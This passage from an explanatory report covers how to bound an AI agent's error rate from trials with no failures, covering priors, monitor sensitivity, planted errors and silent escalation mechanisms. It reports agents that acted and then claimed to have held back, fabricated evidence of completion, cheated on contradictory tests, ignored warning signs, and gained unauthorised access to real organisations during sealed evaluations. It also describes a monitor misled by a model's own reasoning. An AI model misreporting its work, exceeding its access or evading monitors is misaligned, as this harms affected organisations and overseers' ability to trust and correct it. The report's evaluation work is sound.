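| Informed by the old contrast agent | 0.11% |

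The neutral priors disagree because they put different amounts of weight near zero. The Jeffreys prior is U-shaped, with much of its weight close to 0% and 100%. A run of patients without a reaction removes the weight near 100% and leaves the weight near zero, which was there before anyone had treated a patient. These differences between priors would hardly matter if the data included plenty of reactions, but a count of zero does little to correct them. Neutral priors also describe people's beliefs poorly. The uniform prior gives even odds that more than half of all patients will react badly, which no radiologist would accept.

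Winkler and colleagues therefore prefer an informed prior. Theirs has an average risk of 0.15%, the same as for the old contrast agent, and gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. It carries about as much weight as data from 28 earlier patients. The prior is reasonable if the new substance resembles the old one, but a reader who doubts that has no reason to accept the resulting bound of 0.11%, which is about one-sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

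A cautious input does not guarantee a cautious answer. One researcher's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is set at the rule of three's upper bound, the probability that she has the disorder is less than 2%. With the research team's own best estimate of that rate, it is about 5%. Overstating the false-positive rate is cautious when the worry is false alarms, but not when the worry is missing a sick child.

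A prior can also represent near-total ignorance. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses one under which a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. Four weeks without a failure at the shop therefore give a 50% chance of another four, and about a 7% chance of another year. The shop can expect better odds only if it has good evidence from somewhere other than those four weeks.

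### Taking the worst prior that fits the evidence

Few assessors can justify a whole prior distribution, but they may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the error rate meets our target". Conservative Bayesian inference uses only that statement. It considers every prior compatible with the statement and uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the trial. The method grew out of *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

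Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A company wants 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than this limit, *p*, and has designed them to be a hundred times safer, a target of ε. Before the road tests, an assessor believes with probability θ that the cars meet the target. The worst compatible prior then puts all of the belief exactly on the target, with no credit for doing better, and all of the doubt just above the limit, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the cars are within the limit is at least

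θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

| Method | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Classical, as in the rule of three | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.9 | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, θ = 0.1 | 476 million |

A strong prior reduces the required driving by 206 million miles because an assessor with θ at 0.9 is already at least 90% confident, before any driving, that the cars are within the limit. This follows from the target being far stricter than the limit. The 69 million miles raise that confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of the confidence therefore comes from whatever justified the 90%, and a critic should examine that first. Under this method, if the assessor's only stated belief concerns the target, no number of miles will support a claim that the cars are safer than the target.

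The same formula works for an agent in a shop. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and the supplier designed it to achieve 1 in 10,000. The reasoning behind the rule of three requires 2,995 cases without an error. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the agent meets the design target needs 830, one who is 70% sure needs 2,329, and one who is 50% sure needs 3,270. For an assessor with moderate confidence, the Bayesian method therefore reduces the number of cases needed by little or nothing.

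All of this still assumes that the cases are independent. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has some doubt about that. In their examples of systems that almost certainly contain some faults, confidence first rises as clean results accumulate and then falls. It falls because a very long clean run, though it is what a good system would produce, could also mean that the test cases were unusually easy or that nobody was detecting the failures. The longer the run, the more seriously a sceptic has to take those explanations.

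If the system might contain no faults at all, further clean tests do not lower confidence, but they can raise it only to a limit. For example, an assessor might be 70% sure that a program is faultless and see a 10% chance that test outcomes are positively correlated. By Salako and Zhao's formula, that assessor's guaranteed confidence can never exceed about 87.5%, however many clean tests follow. At that point, the assessor instead needs evidence that the cases were hard enough and that someone would have noticed a failure.

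### Where counting runs out

For rare disasters, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider an aircraft computer that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this standard would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for a failure to 114 years.

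Finding and fixing faults during a trial does not solve the problem, because the common faults turn up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers had to run the system for 22 times the average interval between failures to reach an early level of reliability. By the time that interval was nearly four times as long, the total testing time had reached 70 times the new interval. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Every fix may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the system for a long time again.

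Engineers have also had separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that tests of a feasible length can't establish independence at the levels that matter. Testers could run the versions for a hundred years, see no joint failure, and still be wrong about the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. A company that multiplies its agent's error rate by the miss rate of a monitoring program also assumes independence, which is especially doubtful if both run on the same language model.

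The best-known modern example is a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research institute. It is the source of the 275 million miles in the table above, which the rule of three gives as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That figure applies only if nobody dies. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study's method requires about 5 billion miles to show that cars with a realistic number of fatal crashes are 20% safer than human drivers. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote, and driverless fleets have since driven far more.

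These results concern extreme requirements and do not rule out measurement in general. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. The shop could demonstrate an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 2,995 requests without an error, or twelve weeks of ordinary business. Showing that the same agent is unlikely to do something disastrous takes far more evidence. If the shop will accept the deletion of its customer database at most once in a million tasks, it needs about 3 million tasks without a deletion.

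Faster testing helps only up to a point, because the results also have to be checked. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could suffice even for their one-in-a-billion standard. But they add that the tester must work out whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the test. For a refund agent, this checking is most of the work, because software can replay thousands of old requests overnight but somebody then has to decide which refusals were fair.

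### When the log omits the type of failure

Assessors often have to work with records kept for another purpose. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad studied what happens when a log records that a failure occurred but not what kind. Their example is a program in a driverless car that decides whether to intervene in the car's plans. The program can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should.

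When there are no failures, an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference needs the same number of clean decisions with or without the missing detail, because there are no failures to classify.

After a single failure, the number of further correct decisions needed to regain 95% confidence depends heavily on whether the assessor knows the type of failure. In one scenario, the program makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred then needs roughly 10 billion more, while one who knows the type needs about 10 trillion. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of correct decisions is enough.

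This can happen when the earlier evidence leaves open the possibility that a good version of the program almost never misses a real danger and that its few failures are all false alarms. One missed danger is strong evidence against that possibility. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor can still believe it was a false alarm. Both assessors used the worst prior available to them, but the one with the coarse log used a model that left out the type of failure, so the answer was too optimistic even though it looked cautious.

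The extreme figures depend on extreme priors, and the infinite one depends on allowing that one type of failure might be practically impossible. Salako and Muhammad also assume that the labels in a detailed log are correct, which real labels often aren't. Still, the shop should record from the start of a trial whether each error was an overpayment, a wrong refusal or something else, since this takes little effort. If an old log lacks this detail, they recommend running the calculation for every possible mix of failure types and keeping the lowest confidence.

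### Other evidence in place of more cases

Engineers do not judge a bridge only by counting the lorries that have crossed it. They also consider past experience, the design itself and minor incidents. The same kinds of evidence can reduce the number of cases a trial of an AI agent needs, but the three differ a good deal in how much they help.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that adding a supplier's good track record to a long clean test improves confidence, but not dramatically. If a supplier's last four agents all turned out to be safe, and we know nothing else about the supplier, a formula they use gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next one will be safe too. That is encouraging, but it is a weak basis for ruling out a one-in-a-million disaster. The formula also assumes that the new agent is similar to the old ones, and they note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces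 of software are.

An argument from a system's design can show a much lower risk than a count of zero can, provided that the design contains something simple. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system that pairs a complicated component with one so simple that it may have no faults. The assessor can then calculate an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous failure by multiplying the chance that the complicated component fails by the chance that the simple one is imperfect.

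The shop could apply this idea to overpayments. Suppose the agent handled 1,000 requests without trying to pay more than £100, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30% on the rate of such attempts. The payment tool also refuses anything above £100, and an engineer who has checked its few lines of code puts the chance of a fault at 1%. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound on overpayments of about 3 in 100,000 requests, which would take around 100,000 clean cases to show by counting alone. This is not a proper 95% bound, because it mixes a statistical bound with a judgement, and the 1% deserves scrutiny. Even so, the reduction in the number of cases needed is large and fairly believable. But the £100 limit does not protect customers whom the agent wrongly turns away, and there is no equally simple check on whether a refusal was fair.

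Less severe precursor events are the most tempting source because they are common enough to count. Suppose the agent opened the wrong policy page in 20 of the 1,000 chats but corrected itself before answering. If one in 50 such slips normally ends in a wrong refusal, the expected rate of wrong refusals is 2% × 1/50 = 0.04%, well below the 0.30% upper bound from the rule of three.

This result depends on the figure of 1 in 50 for the share of slips that turn out badly. If the shop tries to estimate that share from the same trial, it has 20 slips and no wrong refusals, so the upper bound is 13.9%. Multiplying this by the 2% slip rate gives 0.28%, almost the same as the original 0.30%. The number of slips cancels out because 20/1,000 × 3/20 = 3/1,000. Precursors reduce the testing needed only if the link between minor and serious events comes from other data and still holds for this agent.

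Fewer interventions by supervisors may not mean that an agent is safer. Developers of driverless cars count disengagements, when a human driver has to take over. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn that treating a falling number of disengagements as a sign of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. It gives developers a reason to improve the number instead of the car. Also, as the software gets better, drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so they become less likely to take over when they should. Similarly, if a shop's supervisors step in less every week, the agent may have improved, or the supervisors may have come to trust it more.

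## Why an escalation mechanism may never trigger

The kitchenware shop handled 1,000 requests, and no case went to a human. A perfect agent would produce that result, but so would a bad agent whose monitor nobody had switched on. There are six main explanations for a trial without triggers, and they leave different traces if the shop logged more than the triggers themselves:

| Explanation | What it would mean at the shop | Trace in the logs |
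|---|---|---|
| The agent made no reportable errors | Every refund and refusal was right | Someone rereads chats that nobody flagged, including hard ones, and finds nothing wrong |
| No hard cases arose | The trial ran in June, without late Christmas returns | The case records contain few or no requests of the difficult kind |
| The threshold was too high | The monitoring program raises an alarm at a risk score of 0.9, and no chat scored above 0.85 | Scores that bunch just below the threshold |
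| The agent did not recognise its error | It misread the returns policy and refused with confidence | A report of success next to an order or policy page that contradicts it |
| The monitor could not see the error or was not running | The program checks payments but not refusals, or it crashed in the first week | Fewer cases in the monitor's log than in the agent's, or no record of the relevant fact |
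| People noticed but did not act | The supervisor thought a refusal was harsh and let it go | Dismissed alerts, messages between staff, complaints that arrived some other way |

Several of these reasons can apply to the same trial. A monitoring program that logs only its alarms does little to distinguish them, because the log is empty whether the program was working, set too leniently or switched off. The program should record a time and a score for every case.

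### What silence is worth as evidence

The absence of alarms is evidence of safety only to the extent that a faulty agent would probably have triggered one. If an agent makes a reportable error in 5% of cases and the monitor has sensitivity *s*, the agent triggers a true alarm in a fraction 0.05*s* of cases. The probability of no true alarm in 100 independent cases is then (1 − 0.05*s*)^100, compared with 1 for a faultless agent.

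| Agent | Monitor's sensitivity | Probability of no true alarm in 100 cases | Average number of errors in a silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | Any | 1 | 0 |
| Errs in 5% of cases | 90% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Errs in 5% of cases | 5% | 0.78 | 4.8 |

Under the good monitor, silence is about 100 times as likely from the faultless agent as from the faulty one. Someone who began with even odds should end up 99% sure that the agent is faultless. Under the weak monitor, silence is only 1.3 times as likely from the faultless agent, and the same person should end up 56% sure. About 1,840 silent cases under the weak monitor would provide as much evidence as 100 under the good one.

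The shop's trial was longer, but it may still produce no true alarm if errors are rarer. An agent that mishandles 1% of requests makes about 10 errors in 1,000 requests. If the monitor detects 5% of errors, there is a 61% chance that the trial will end without a true alarm.

In practice, sensitivity can be as low as about 5% or as high as about 90%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

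Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, which it was about to make the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users might do better. But real users approve 97% of permission requests in normal use, which suggests that many approve by habit. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, an agent that errs in 5% of cases has an even chance of getting through 100 cases without an error being caught. The shop does not know what share of errors its own supervisor catches, but it could measure this directly by planting known errors and counting how many she finds.

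### Missing false alarms

A working monitor normally raises some false alarms, so a complete absence of alarms can be suspicious. Suppose earlier tests show that a monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless cases. It would stay silent through 100 harmless cases with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13, while a monitor that is off would always stay silent. If the estimated chance that the monitor was off was 10% beforehand, a silent run of 100 cases should raise it to about 46%.

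Over the shop's full 1,000 requests, a working monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise no alarms in about one of every 600 million such trials. If the monitor raises none, the shop should conclude that it was off, or that its false-alarm rate was far below 2%, before concluding anything about the agent.

The check is weaker for a monitor that rarely gives false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both stages of the classifier. A quick filter looks at each action that needs review, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flagged.

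| | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Probability of silence over 100 harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 0.0001 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 0.67 |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The complete system would often raise no alarms over 100 harmless actions, so the absence of alarms would be little help in telling whether it was running. The figures for missed actions come from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

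### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026 suggest that triggers are common in ordinary use. People who have used it for about 10 sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users do so in around 9%. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. At the 5% rate, the chance of 100 independent turns passing without an interruption is 0.6%. Refund chats differ from coding sessions, but a trial in which nobody interrupted and the agent never asked anything still needs an explanation.

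Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often because they supervise it differently, rather than because it works worse for them. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have completed 750 sessions. Someone who approves every step in advance has less need to interrupt than someone who lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks. The interruption rate therefore reflects how people supervise as well as how often the agent errs, so it can't be used to compare trials with different approval rules.

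Claude Code also asks for clarification over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, the kind of stop that matters most for safety. Evaluators can test whether an agent stops when it should only if they decide beforehand which cases call for a stop.

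### Testing whether agents know when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should do the task in one version of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as two records now contradicting each other, means that it should refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

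Across 17 models, the average score was 80.6% on the tasks that the agent should do and 59.1% on those where it should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably better at recognising when to stop. When an agent should have held back, its behaviour fell into four groups, which would look quite different in a shop's logs:

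| What the agent did | Share of runs | What the shop would find |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or asked | 59.9% | An escalation |
| Stopped without acting or explaining why | 17.8% | An unfinished request and no escalation |
| Carried on as normal | 19.7% | An apparently successful request |
| Acted, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% | A refusal in the chat and an action in the tool log |

If a shop relies on the agent to escalate its own cases, a sensitivity of about 60% is a reasonable first guess. Counting only escalations would miss the cases where the agent stopped without escalating. In the last group, agents sometimes cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The customer then had no flight, even though the agent had spotted the problem.

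In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back had already received the warning in a tool result. Agents had the most trouble with conflicting evidence, getting an average of 28% of pairs right, compared with 67% when they lacked a tool they needed. A refund agent faces conflicting evidence when the courier's delivery date differs from the one in the order record.

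The tasks are simulated, each contains one clear problem, and newer models have appeared since. But progress has been uneven. Recent Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by holding back more reliably, while GPT-5 models became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

Results also vary widely across the other tests Bouke collects. On one set of 1,036 impossible tasks, nine models wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. In another test, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions, but on only 9% when it could flag the task for a human. An agent may therefore stay silent partly because it has no convenient way to report a problem. Most evaluations can't show this, because only 26 of the 102 in Bouke's audit counted safe stopping as a separate outcome.

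### Errors that the agent does not recognise

An agent can't escalate an error it mistakes for success. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, the agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They usually stopped once their own tests passed, but these tests were a poor guide to whether their work was correct. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-test, 52.7% also passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. By these figures, a passing self-test was only about 1.1 times as likely after correct work as after faulty work, which makes it even less informative than the absence of an alert from the weak monitor above.

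*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) offers a good explanation of why an agent may never escalate. The agent it tested worked in business software and almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job properly. The software returned an error message when the agent made a technical mistake, such as using a wrong field name, but accepted entries that broke business policy. Similarly, a refund agent's payment tool will reject a nonexistent order number but will not flag an unfair refusal.

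Confidence scores have the same problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three coding agents succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks and systematically overestimated their chances. In an example run, the estimate was 72% before the agent had written any code and 78% once work was under way. If the shop's agent gave similar estimates, a rule to ask for help below 80% confidence would trigger, but the same rule set at 70% never would.

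Some agents also report success when they have reason to doubt it. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of coding agents' logs, found made-up evidence of results or completion in 26% of failed runs. It also found that 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered, so a log without errors or corrections may mean that the tasks were easy or that the log left out intermediate steps.

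### Sixteen agents and one defective database entry

In the clearest experiment on this subject, the agents recorded warning signs and had a working escalation channel, but did not use it to report those signs. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave sixteen separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 the same task of finding the best material for storing methane in a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks, which are crystals full of tiny pores. Each agent had a week, but the sessions lasted only 33 to 79 hours, and twelve ended because the agent had reached its $280 spending limit.

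Kim randomly assigned eight agents to work under seven enforced checks. These included a check of the material's structure, random audits, and a rule that the agent must rerun its main calculation before reporting it. The other eight received the same scientific standards, but only as advice. Before the experiment, Kim had audited the database for defective entries and withheld the results from the agents.

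The agents took very different approaches and reported examining between 106 and 5,006 materials. Yet fifteen of the sixteen named the same entry as the best, with a storage capacity of about 207 cubic centimetres of gas per cubic centimetre of material. That entry was defective because someone preparing the database had removed charged groups of atoms that sit between the real crystal's layers, along with leftover solvent. The simulation treated the resulting gaps as room for methane. The best non-defective entry had a capacity of about 199. The sixteenth agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined the defective entry.

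At least ten agents recorded oddities, such as exposed copper atoms, a low density or an unusually large share of empty space, but took each one as a reason for the material's excellent performance. One agent calculated that the copper atoms carried a charge of +8 with nothing in the file to balance it, which should have exposed the defect. It then balanced the charge with negative groups that it expected to be there. None of the agents rejected the entry or escalated it because of these warning signs.

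The escalation channel worked throughout. The agents used it 58 times, 54 times about computing infrastructure and 4 times about their written instructions, but never about the error that mattered. The total shows only that the agents knew how to escalate, so trials should report triggers by type of problem. The agents may have had little to gain from raising a scientific doubt, because the rules guaranteed only that messages would be read, not answered, and no reply gave scientific guidance. But they also had instructions to investigate suspicious results, and could have rejected the entry on their own.

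The enforced checks did change the agents' behaviour:

| | Eight agents with enforced checks | Eight agents without |
|---|---|---|
| Reran the main calculation from saved files before reporting it | 8 | 1 |
| Named the defective entry as the best material | 7 | 8 |
| Recognised that the entry was incomplete | 0 | 0 |

The checks had no detectable effect on whether the conclusion was valid. Kim points out that the experiment had essentially no power to detect an effect, since nearly every agent made the same mistake. The result is therefore not evidence that checks are useless in general. These checks failed because rerunning a calculation on an incomplete file gives the same wrong answer. One agent did this and passed every audit. Similarly, if the shop used a second program to recalculate each refund from the same wrong delivery date, it would confirm the mistake.

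The agents' agreement added little evidence, because they were copies of one model reading one database. Their figures for the defective entry were almost identical, but for this kind of error the sixteen agents were closer to one observation than to sixteen. The agents did show some competence, since their reports together included all nine of the best valid materials in Kim's independent calculation.

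The experiment covers one model and one task, so it can't establish how often agents ignore warning signs. We know about the mistake only because Kim had looked for defective entries in advance. Without that audit, the record would have shown a reproducible result, near-unanimous agreement and no scientific escalations.

### Monitors that were not running

Kim's experiment also had monitoring problems before it began. In a pilot with two agents, more than a dozen signals that seemed to show success turned out to reflect something else. A simulation could report a normal finish after a fatal error, and file timestamps could suggest that a dead session was still active. Nobody had tested the watchdog, a program that detects stalled agents, on a live process. Kim then required success to be judged from the output itself. The same rule is good for monitors, so the shop should look for the scores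 its monitor produced rather than an indicator that the monitor is on.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more serious case. During tests in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified all three by the next day. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to about three months.

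Anthropic's usual monitoring for released models was not running in these tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either. US Rep. Casar's office argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, using automated tools after the fact. Sampling is a weak way to find rare events. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later searched. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

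In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that even the dedicated search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic did not find until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

According to the developer's account that Bouke quotes, the agent in the fourth incident tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. A count of successful escalations would be zero for this run. An organization running a trial should therefore log every attempt to escalate, and test beforehand that an attempt reaches a person.

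A running monitor can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on a transcript from the three original incidents, in which the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is a reason for the shop to use a monitor that checks the order and the policy directly instead of relying on the agent's explanation of why it refused a refund.

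### Alerts that people dismiss

An alert does not help if the person who receives it decides that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some of its models' training tasks as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that flawed tasks then stayed in training longer than they should have.

Reviewers may dismiss real alerts because most alerts are false. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and apply the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage classifier to 100,000 actions:

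| | Dangerous actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 93 | 8,492 | 1 in 92 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 1 in 6 |

A reviewer who received every alert from the first filter would be right to dismiss almost all of them, and would soon expect the next one to be false too. The second stage makes the reviewer's job manageable, though it adds 10 missed actions. That may well be worthwhile, but it means a trial with "no confirmed incidents" could have had hundreds of alerts. The shop should publish how many alerts its monitor raised, how many its staff dismissed, and why.

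## Measuring the errors that monitors missed

A full list of alerts leaves out the errors that didn't trigger one. The shop has to test its monitoring to estimate how many errors it missed, much as drug researchers have to show that a trial could have detected a problem.

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the US drug regulator, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The same idea applies to safety. If a trial reports that a drug caused no more harm than a placebo, readers need separate evidence that the trial could have detected a difference. A trial that does find a difference has already shown this.

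Heart-safety researchers get this evidence from a positive control, a drug already known to have the effect they are looking for. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and regulators start to worry when the increase reaches about 5 milliseconds. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022) recommends that investigators include a positive control when they test a new drug for this effect. If they fail to detect the control's effect, they cannot rely on a negative result for the new drug. The control's effect should not be too large, because a study that detects a large effect might still miss one of 5 milliseconds.

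The shop can do the same with planted errors, which are faults it inserts on purpose. A £6,000 refund for a saucepan would be like a positive control with too large an effect, because a supervisor who notices it might still miss a polite refusal based on the wrong returns policy.

### How to plant errors

1. Choose realistic faults. The best source is mistakes from earlier logs, including subtle ones, such as a refusal that applies the 30-day limit to a Christmas present.
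2. Hide them from the monitor. Someone other than the supervisor writes the faulty replies and makes them look like the agent's. She may know that tests happen, but not when.
3. Insert them at a low rate, such as 20 among 1,000 requests. If every fifth chat contained an error, she would be more alert than usual.
4. Protect real customers. The shop invents the customers and orders for the planted cases, uses a dummy payment account, and keeps these cases out of its accounts and the agent's results.
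5. Count the catches, using a definition fixed beforehand. If the supervisor notices a planted refusal but lets it go, that is a miss.

Suppose she catches 14 of 20. Her estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%.

This changes what a count of zero can show. If the agent errs with probability *p* and the monitor catches a share *s* of errors, the chance that a case produces a caught error is *p* × *s*. With no caught errors in *n* cases, the rule of three therefore limits *p* × *s*, not *p*, to about 3/*n*. Dividing by *s* gives the corrected upper bound:

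*p* ≤ 3/(*n* × *s*)

| Monitor's sensitivity | Upper bound, 0 detected in 100 cases | Upper bound, 0 detected in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 70% | 4.3% | 0.43% |
| 46% (45.7% before rounding) | 6.6% | 0.66% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.0% |

The shop should quote the bound calculated with a sensitivity of 46%, because 20 planted errors leave a lot of doubt about the 70% estimate. That bound holds with at least 92.5% confidence rather than 95%, since there is a 5% risk of a lucky trial and a further 2.5% risk that the true sensitivity is below the interval. If the shop planted 100 errors and the supervisor caught 70, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%, and the cautious bound for 100 cases would fall from 6.6% to 5.0%.

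Average sensitivity can also be much higher than sensitivity to one kind of error. If she caught all 10 planted overpayments but only 4 of the 10 planted wrong refusals, the total is still 14, but her sensitivity to wrong refusals is about 40%. The upper bound on the rate of wrong refusals in 1,000 suitable cases is then 0.75%, and it is higher still once the shop accounts for the uncertainty of an estimate based on only ten planted refusals.

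A high catch rate can also be misleading if the monitor flags a lot of correct work. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a small language model that saw only the customer's request and that reply could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often.

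Mohammadi recommends pairing each example that contains a planted fault with a correct version, then subtracting the flag rate for the correct versions from the rate for the faulty ones. If the shop's supervisor flags 14 of 20 faulty chats (70%) and 10 of their 20 correct versions (50%), the difference is only 20 percentage points, so she is much less discerning than the 70% suggests.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

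Airports have used this method for years. Threat image projection software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took over four years at a European airport. The software added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

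Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the method measures a real ability. But screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The planted images may have been easier to spot because some looked unrealistic, as screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of such images did. The hit rate for planted images also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had come to recognise them. The shop should therefore treat its 70% as probably too high, and replace its planted errors regularly.

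Buser and colleagues found that telling good screeners from poor ones with acceptable reliability took roughly 100 planted images per screener, and more when the images were easy. With twenty planted errors, the shop can roughly estimate how well its monitoring works, but it can't rank its supervisors fairly.

When a screener catches a planted image of a threat, she has to examine the bag again without it, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. Screeners who only ever see planted threats may also assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted threat. A shop supervisor could develop the same habit and dismiss anything that turns out not to be a test.

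Planting errors may itself improve detection, because people tend to miss things that rarely occur, and planting makes errors less rare. If the shop measures its supervisor's sensitivity during the trial and then stops planting errors, she may catch a smaller share of real errors afterwards. It would be safer to keep planting errors for as long as the shop relies on that measurement.

A more basic objection is that planted errors resemble only the failures somebody has thought of. A shop that plants overpayments and wrong refusals learns little about whether its supervisor would notice the agent inventing a loyalty discount. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, that illustrates the problem. When the AI detected every error of the types it could recognise, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions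 to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27.

The objection seems right, but it weakens good results more than bad ones. A supervisor who misses half of the familiar errors has a problem, however many unfamiliar ones she catches. If she catches nearly all the familiar ones, the shop still has to look for errors it did not expect.

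### Auditing the outputs that nobody flagged

An audit looks for unexpected errors in real outputs. Software draws a random sample from all the outputs that nobody flagged, because choosing the most recent or shortest chats could bias the results. The auditor compares each output with the order and the policy in force at the time. Mixing in some flagged outputs without labelling them helps keep her from assuming that every output has already passed.

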